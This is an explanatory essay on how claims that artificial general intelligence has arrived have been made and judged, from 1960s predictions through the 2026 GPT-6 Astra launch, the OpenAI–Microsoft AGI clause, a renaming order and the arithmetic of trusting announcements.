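In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had co-written some of the first AI programs and later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His prediction is easy to check because it had a date and a standard. In 1985 no machine could do most jobs or hold a sensible conversation about them.

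In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said it would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky later insisted that *Life* had misquoted him. Today's models can discuss Shakespeare, but nobody has shown one greasing a car in an ordinary garage, so the list is still unfinished 48 years after 1978, the latest year in the quoted prediction.

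Both men had some evidence. Programs of the time could prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, which most people find hard, so it seemed natural that tasks people find easier would follow. Many of those tasks turned out to be harder to program.

### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which describes it as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. As evidence, they reported that GPT-4 could write code that drew a unicorn, pass mock programming interviews, and explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

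Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete AGI, but acknowledged that it didn't learn from experience, which the paper's definition required. The paper therefore claimed less than people remember. Its bigger weakness was that outsiders couldn't repeat the tests, because the version tested wasn't public and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. On a later test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 fell far short of AGI.

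In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although any later computer is far better. They considered the models general because of the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input the models could handle, and because users could teach them new tasks in a prompt.

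Later events don't count against this claim, because it depends on breadth, which the models had. But such a low threshold makes AGI much less important, since by this definition the world had AGI for years before any model could be trusted with a day's office work.

### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published the most careful case that AGI has arrived, a comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. It is by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, academics at the University of California San Diego whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning.

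They start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that "a human" can't mean a top expert at every task, because no such person exists. Marie Curie, for example, won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was no expert in number theory. They conclude that general intelligence requires the breadth and depth that people already accept as enough in one another.

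Next, they argue that people wrongly demand some things of machines. In their view, a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since people aren't. It also doesn't have to be able to do everything, think the way humans do, or surpass them.

Chen and colleagues then ask what would count as evidence of general intelligence. People can't inspect each other's minds, so they judge intelligence from what others say and do, and Turing proposed judging machines the same way. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is roughly what Turing asked for, such as ordinary conversation and school exams. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The highest is superhuman performance, such as revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that AGI exists because they judge that language models have reached the first two levels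 and that the highest isn't necessary, since hardly any people reach it.

### What passing Turing's test proves

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must tell which is which. Turing chose conversation because questions can cover almost any subject. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* says people long thought that the test was nearly impossible to pass and that passing it would be a strong sign of AGI.

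In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. The judges were therefore right only 27% of the time, and the model easily beat Turing's figure. Without that role, judges took it for the human 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

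Intelligence can't be the whole explanation if a paragraph of acting instructions doubles the result. Five minutes is also too short to find out whether someone can follow a long argument or remember one from last week. A two-hour test with expert judges, as in the stricter Metaculus question, would be much better evidence.

### The objections Chen and colleagues answer

Chen and colleagues also reply to ten objections. One is that language models are parrots that only repeat their training text. They answer that the models solve new problems, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 have since made that answer much stronger. Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. They reply that a system has one if it can predict what would happen under different conditions, for example that a dropped glass shatters and a dropped pillow doesn't. Such predictions show some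 causal knowledge, but the example is easy, and the agents that failed to repair greenhouses would also have known that a dropped glass shatters.

They don't think a lack of a body matters, since nobody would deny that Stephen Hawking was intelligent. They also don't think a general intelligence needs its own goals. In their view, a machine that only answers questions could still be intelligent, though it wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy. They don't think inventing facts rules out intelligence either, since people have false memories too.

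Chen and colleagues give a less satisfactory answer on learning. Critics say models need far more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance, and that slow learning doesn't make the resulting ability less real. This may be right about training, but models also retain nothing new afterwards unless somebody saves notes for them. A patient with severe amnesia is still intelligent, which supports Chen and colleagues, but couldn't do most jobs.

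Anyone who accepts their definition should probably accept their conclusion. Unevenness alone doesn't refute it, since more than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll would have walked to the car wash. But the definition doesn't put a number on "enough", so another careful person could look at the same results and say the depth isn't sufficient yet, and no test could show that they were wrong.

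### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He ended by welcoming the reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

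Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The launch page doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Brockman, in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, acknowledged that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined hadn't come.

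Brockman was giving a personal view and didn't define AGI, although OpenAI has had a definition since 2018. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* sets Astra's scores beside that definition. Astra scored 72.6% at operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. These are large improvements, but without human scores on the same tasks, they can't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

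Reliability is another problem. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can handle 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. If Astra is AGI, it may not have been the first. Goldstuck notes that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66.

### Jensen Huang's definitions

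Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He congratulated OpenAI and mentioned that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*, which quotes most of the post. Huang also promised that 400,000 more processors were coming. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

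The post contained no definition, but Huang had spoken about AGI before:

- In 2023 he described it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years.
- In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked when AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, as Fortune (2026) reports.
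- In August he said AI had reached AGI for many tasks but that such milestones made little sense, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*.

He has a reasonable case by the 2023 definition, since models now do well on nearly every written test that people take. The March definition, which is Fridman's, is odd because most people couldn't build a billion-dollar company either. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* points out that the question didn't require the company to last. The known results of AI running shops aren't encouraging. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop whose AI manager fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

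### What other specialists made of Astra

The AGI Society, which runs the field's main research conference, published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI. One test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and another requires it to attend university as a student. Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for.

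For some tests, including Turing's, the comparison uses results from earlier GPT models because nobody has published one for Astra. It also separates Astra's work from that of a stronger internal model. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The stronger model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is AGI, though Astra might pass some of the tests that nobody has given it.

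Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, which created the ARC-AGI-3 games, called Astra the best model the organization had ever tested and its performance "a meaningful step change", in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with François Chollet, said the evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI, according to The Next Web. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for the "general" in AGI.

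Goertzel's and Bach's objections are more basic. Goertzel thinks the human level is arbitrary, in which case what Astra can do matters more than whether it is slightly above or below that level. Bach objects to how much data such systems need to become capable, which exam scores don't measure.

The consultancy Forrester accepted that AGI was here in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It divides AGI into four stages and places Astra at the first, "competent". A system at this stage works within a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. Forrester deserves some credit for writing this description before Astra existed. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision is close to what most people call narrow AI, so Forrester's definition of AGI is less demanding than almost any other.

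### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks he had helped write almost two years earlier. He and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, set out the list in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* There, Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000.

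Four of the tasks are things one might expect of an ordinary adult:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two need an expert:

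5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

The other four are at the limit of what anybody can do:

7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, on the same terms.
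10. Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide. One system doesn't have to do everything, but ten separate systems wouldn't count. The judges are to consider whether AI could do a task at a modest cost, so it can pass even if no company has tried. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

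Marcus's immediate reaction to Astra was that, as far as he knew, no AI system had done any of the ten, though he called Astra a genuine advance. He also said it was vindicating to see an OpenAI product build explicit symbolic models of the world, as he had urged for years, in a remark quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. The judges haven't ruled, but by 6 September Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

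One or two looked about right in September but may be slightly low now. The video game task is the clearest candidate, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The task on proofs is another, since Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as millions of lines of checked code and Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet's test is different because it requires 20 papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures, but a current model could plausibly manage that if somebody tried. On discoveries, judges would have to decide whether a famous theorem counts as science and whether six weeks of a mathematician's guidance is "little or no" help.

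Passing would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agree, but failing would be much weaker evidence against it. A system that did the first six tasks would still need two of the last four to reach eight, including at least one of a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. Hardly any person could do that, so a machine could fail the test and still match an ordinary adult at everything. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the original post, calling those tasks close to superintelligence.

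### Astra against the definitions

| Definition or test | Astra or a successor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | satisfied | breadth is enough, and weaker models had it in 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues in *Nature* | satisfied | they already counted earlier models |
| Forrester's "competent" AGI | satisfied, in Forrester's judgement | allows close supervision and a single domain |
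| Morris and colleagues | Level 1 satisfied, Level 2 undecided | Level 2 has no agreed list of tasks |
| Turing's test | not tested | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| ARC Prize: human efficiency at learning | one good result, most of it not tested | the games cover only a small part of what people learn |
| Burnell and colleagues | not tested | some of the necessary tests were still missing in March |
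| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points | no score, probably fails | lasting memory alone is worth 10 points for storage |
| OpenAI's charter | not satisfied on current evidence | GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch's employee standard on none of its tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage: 8 of 10 tasks | not satisfied so far | one or two, by Marcus's September estimate |
| Fridman's billion-dollar company | not shown | no known example |

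The definitions that Astra satisfies set either a low level or no particular level. OpenAI's own definition is among the harder ones to satisfy. Epoch's tasks are only a small sample of paid work, so a broader test could give a different result, but the current one is evidence against Brockman's claim.

### The panel that was meant to decide

For several years, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have had legal effects, because its agreement with Microsoft, which began in 2019, limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that was, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely to get out of its obligations.

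The two companies changed this on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it before the main consequences followed (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't say who would choose the experts, what definition they would use or how long they would have. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said late in 2025 that "we built AGIs", but evidently neither company treated this as a declaration.

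On 27 April 2026, six months after creating the panel, they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) lists the new terms, which don't mention AGI or a panel.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
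| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed. The published summary leaves some doubt about the research methods, but Brockman seemed to resolve it in September. According to Huxiu, when he was asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement. No panel therefore has to verify his claim. An expert verdict would have been useful only if the panel had published its definition and reasons.

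### Moving the threshold, or never setting one

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that critics move the threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a new model impresses people, someone (usually Gary Marcus) finds simple tasks it gets wrong and says they require true intelligence, a bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find new ones.

There is a lot of truth in this. Solving Winograd schemas and passing Turing's test were supposed to be strong evidence of human-like understanding, and few critics changed their minds when machines did so. But replacing a test can be reasonable. Models that could solve Winograd schemas still advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash, so the schemas must have measured less than their designers hoped. It is unreasonable, though, to treat failure on a test as proof that a machine lacks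 intelligence and then dismiss success on the same test as meaningless.

Marcus does this less than he used to. His list has a number, a deadline and judges, and in September 2026 he used the same list he had signed in December 2024. Chollet's criterion is harder to pin down. If AGI arrives only when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, someone can always argue that such a task may still be found.

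Only some of the people who announce AGI deserve the opposite complaint, that they never say what would prove them wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explained what they meant, and so did Chen and colleagues, although they chose their standards after seeing what the models could do. The complaint fits Huang, who has talked about AGI in several incompatible ways since 2023, and Brockman, who had a definition available and didn't use it.

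The second complaint is the more serious one for the September claims. Models can at least be tested on the harder tasks that critics keep proposing, and have passed a great many of them, but nobody can test a claim that Astra is AGI in a spiritual sense. Huxiu argues that AGI can't have arrived because the disagreement would have stopped if it had. That doesn't follow either, because people who use different definitions would still disagree about a machine that met all but one of them.

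## What premature claims do to investors, governments and researchers

Investors, officials and researchers have to decide how seriously to take an AGI announcement even when nobody can test it. Most of them will never examine the model, so they have to judge the speaker, especially how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model meets a stated definition of AGI, and that its developer would announce AGI 90% of the time if it did. Out of 100 such models, 20 would meet the definition, and the developer would announce 18 of them. If the developer also announced AGI for 60% of the 80 models that fell short, there would be 48 false announcements, so

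P(true | claim) = 18 / (18 + 48) = 27%

A more careful developer, who announced AGI for only 10% of the models that fell short, would make 8 false announcements:

P(true | claim) = 18 / (18 + 8) = 69%

Both developers use the same words and are equally likely to announce a real success. They differ only in their rate of false claims. If that rate rose to 90%, an announcement would carry no information, and the listener's estimate should stay at 20%.

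Hearing the claim from more people strengthens the evidence only if they judge independently. If five careless developers independently make the claim about the same model, belief should rise to about 65%, but if four of them are repeating the first, it should stay at 27%. Jensen Huang's post about Astra, which congratulated a customer on a model trained with his company's chips, is closer to repetition.

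Too few AGI claims have been settled for anyone to know how often they prove false. How much the speaker would lose by making a false claim gives some indication of whether to believe it. The April 2026 changes to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft removed both a financial reason to declare AGI early and the expert panel that would have checked the declaration. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, the OpenAI test closest to its charter's definition. A listener should give less weight to a claim when the speaker chose which results to publish, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

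### Funding after early promises

AI's founders made large promises to their funders. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that in much less than 25 years people would have the means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". In the usual account, funders eventually lost patience and an "AI winter" followed from about 1974 to 1980.

Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* disputes much of that story. Two cuts are well documented. American funding for machine translation dried up after a damning 1966 report by a scientific panel, ALPAC. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned a sceptical report from the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, specifically to justify withdrawing funds from one laboratory in Edinburgh. It is unclear whether his report caused a wider collapse. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers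 almost tripled in the next five years, from 1,241 to 3,500.

Politics also played a part. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department, AI's main sponsor, to research with a direct military use. Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War and the military's hold on universities, and the restriction would have constrained AI research even if Simon had promised nothing. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), funding for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell, but their sponsor began to demand interim reports and tangible results.

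The AI bust of the late 1980s is an example of how premature claims can hurt both investors and researchers. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, for instance to diagnose blood infections. At a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI", quoted in *A History of AI*, a speaker worried that excessive expectations would end in disaster. The bust followed within a few years, and Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* blames it on a bubble of hype. Ted Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that such busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

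The technology still worked, and by one estimate more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use in the late 1990s. The National Research Council considers the name one of their biggest problems, because "expert" implied an ability that the programs lacked outside a narrow field. Some users started calling them knowledge-based systems instead.

Evidence about investment today is thinner. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI suits venture capital because its promises lie too far ahead for anyone to check. A promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date can attract money for years, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much money AGI claims bring in. AI companies' fast-growing revenue also gives investors a reason to pay high prices. An economist could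 check whether the share prices of listed AI companies jump when somebody announces AGI, although other news on the same day would make the effect hard to isolate.

### Policy for machines that do not exist yet

Expectations of superintelligence had reached governments by 2023. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes that the British prime minister referred to superintelligent AI after meeting AI executives, and that Britain's AI summit that autumn centred on safety instead of jobs, privacy or human rights. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Sam Altman proposed to Congress that developers need a licence for future systems, and said the scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time.

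In these documented cases, officials discussed or planned for machines that nobody had built. The harm from doing so has been argued but not documented. O'Shaughnessy worried that governments would neglect problems AI was already causing, that licensing would shut out small companies, and that decisions would move to security forums where civil rights groups are not represented.

Some of O'Shaughnessy's argument looks less convincing three years later. Every leading model since then has been more powerful than those of mid-2023, so commitments about hypothetical systems soon applied to products on sale. O'Shaughnessy also thought that progress might stall for lack of data or money, and it hasn't. The point about licences holds up better, because a small company has to pay to comply with a licensing rule whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

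Officials can also act on the term AGI without settling what it means. Salvaggio describes how the definition changed during a 2025 interview with Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI. AGI was first defined as a system that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. The definition was then scaled back to "extraordinarily capable" systems, expanded again, and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio notes would include calculators. A government could justify quite different policies depending on which definition it used.

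### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. In federal usage, the term now covers spam filters and film recommendation programs as well as Astra.

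A label that applies to every system gives no information about any particular one. In the earlier example, this would mean that the government always used the words, whether or not a machine surpassed people, so a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that it did should not change that estimate.

The order has had little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, imposes no duty on private companies and carries no penalty. However, Trump later wrote that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" the enemy. The order could matter more if Congress adopts a new definition. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose one, and the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns of complications if federal wording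 diverges from state laws and international standards.

Some confusion is already visible. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls a project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. The week the article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He presumably meant machines far beyond human ability, but under the order's definition his ban would also cover spam filters.

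The official reasons for renaming AI "super intelligence" are about image as much as ability. A White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* says the name conveys what the technology can really do, and Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving public opinion, and cites a poll in which 73% of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. It is unknown whether the new name changes anyone's opinion or misleads people about what AI can do. A pollster could find out cheaply by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence".

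### Six problems for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal itself damages research, even when nobody claims to have reached it. They list six "traps":

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | people share a word and assume they share a goal | news reports and papers that repeat AGI claims without asking what the term means |
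| Supercharging bad science | concepts are too vague for an experiment to refute | calling a model imaginative because it links objects to their surroundings |
| Presuming value-neutrality | a political or ethical choice passes for a technical one | definitions of "universal" intelligence that don't say whose goals count |
| Goal lottery | incentives or luck select the goal, not its merit | chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
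| Generality debt | researchers put off hard decisions because a general tool will supposedly handle them | papers that praise generality and never define it |
| Normalized exclusion | the people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say | a reported contract that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit |

Their remedies are more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and approaches, and a wider range of people choosing them.

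The paper gives plenty of evidence that these problems exist in AI research. It argues, but doesn't show, that talk of AGI makes them worse. The argument is plausible for the first two problems, since the definitions compared earlier in this reference conflict and a claim that nobody can refute is poor science in any field. Showing the effect would require comparing papers that present their work as a step towards AGI with similar papers that don't, and checking which results hold up.

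Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer the objection that better definitions would solve the problem. They accept that Morris and colleagues' grid avoids the first trap, but think the term has too much cultural weight for careful definitions to control. They say less about what the goal has produced. They suggest dividing computing power more evenly among different aims. The companies that instead put most of theirs into a few very broad models got systems that prove theorems, write software and control robots. Narrower goals might have served people better, but the record since 2025 makes this suggestion harder to defend than when they wrote it.

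### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back about two hours later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that some numbers had changed. A few changed again the next day.

| Result | 2:23 p.m. | about 5:20 p.m. | next day |
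|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of invented facts | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of invented facts | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's model went from 10 points to 20 and then to 15 in little more than a day.

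OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of these corrections went against OpenAI's interest. The higher cybersecurity score made Astra's predecessor look better, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up.

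Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW suspect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Rerunning a test can raise the published score even without cheating. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, a company that runs a test five times and publishes the best result will gain about 2.3 points on average. But Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI said scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. The archived pages show that the scores changed, but not why.

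Readers can't judge whether the drop in the error rate from 4.2% to 2% was noise, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions. With 500 questions, errors would have fallen from 21 to 10, which could happen by chance, though it's unlikely. With 5,000, they would have fallen from 210 to 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

Many outlets compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with Astra's 99.9% instead of the 62.7% that Astra scored in the same harness as Sol. This comparison did the clearest harm to readers, but it was on no list of corrections. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake.

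### The cost of noticing too late

Denying progress can mislead people just as much, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a critic says "this is not AGI" about 95% of the models that fall short and about 80% of those that meet the definition. A listener who gave a model a 20% chance of being AGI should lower that only to about 17% after hearing the critic. Such critics are right most of the time because most models aren't AGI, but they give little warning when one is.

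AI research has suffered before because progress was recognised late. In 1971 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a five-year programme on understanding continuous speech, at $3 million a year. It aimed to build a system that could handle 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. A system called HARPY came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, as the National Research Council recounts. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second phase and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. Yet Dragon Systems' dictation software, the market leader in the late 1990s, descended directly from the work that DARPA had stopped funding.

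Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how the field neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry put its money into expert systems. People can evidently overrate one approach while underrating another. Forecasters have also recently underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades.

Governments also don't need to be sure before they prepare. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit and that being caught unprepared would cost 10. Preparation is then worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so the 27% left by a careless developer's announcement is enough. The original 20% was also enough, so the government should have started before any announcement. A licensing law that cost 5 units would need a probability above 50%. That threshold lies between 27% and the other developer's 69%, so a government that can't tell the two developers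 apart will either act too soon or wait too long.

The harm done so far by a lack of preparation is as hard to measure as the harm from hype, but the risks are no longer hypothetical. Live Science reports that safety concerns made OpenAI abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. O'Shaughnessy's choice between present and future problems is now less sharp because some of the future ones have arrived.

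Officials who prepare for an AGI that doesn't appear may ignore the next warning, even if it comes from somebody more careful. This is a reason to include a probability and a definition of AGI in an early warning, so that people can later judge whether it was reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong.

### What makes a claim informative

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The agency and the National Bureau of Standards then held annual evaluations that attracted companies and universities DARPA wasn't funding. Good techniques spread quickly, and nobody had to argue afterwards about whether a system had met its goal. Critics thought the tests narrowed the range of ideas that researchers tried, which is a real drawback. But a definition fixed in advance would have helped HARPY's makers a lot, and it would help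 anyone who now says that a model is AGI just as much.

Outside testing matters because developers are often involved in the tests whose results they report. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to its problems while building its o3 model, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal version of the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

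Readers also need to know the harness and the cost behind a score. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to finishing every level, so a score given without its harness could reflect either setup. On the first version of that benchmark, o3 cost about $30 a task in one setting, which an employer might consider paying, and about $3,000 in another, which an employer would reject.

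Speakers most often leave out the failures, and this can undo everything else. Suppose a model that isn't AGI has a 10% chance of passing any one good test by luck. If its developer tries nine such tests, the results are independent, and only the passes become public, the chance of having something to announce is

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

Every test in this example is as strict as the careful developer's. Hiding the failed ones alone raises the rate of false claims from 10% to 61%, and a listener who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell the two kinds of announcement apart.
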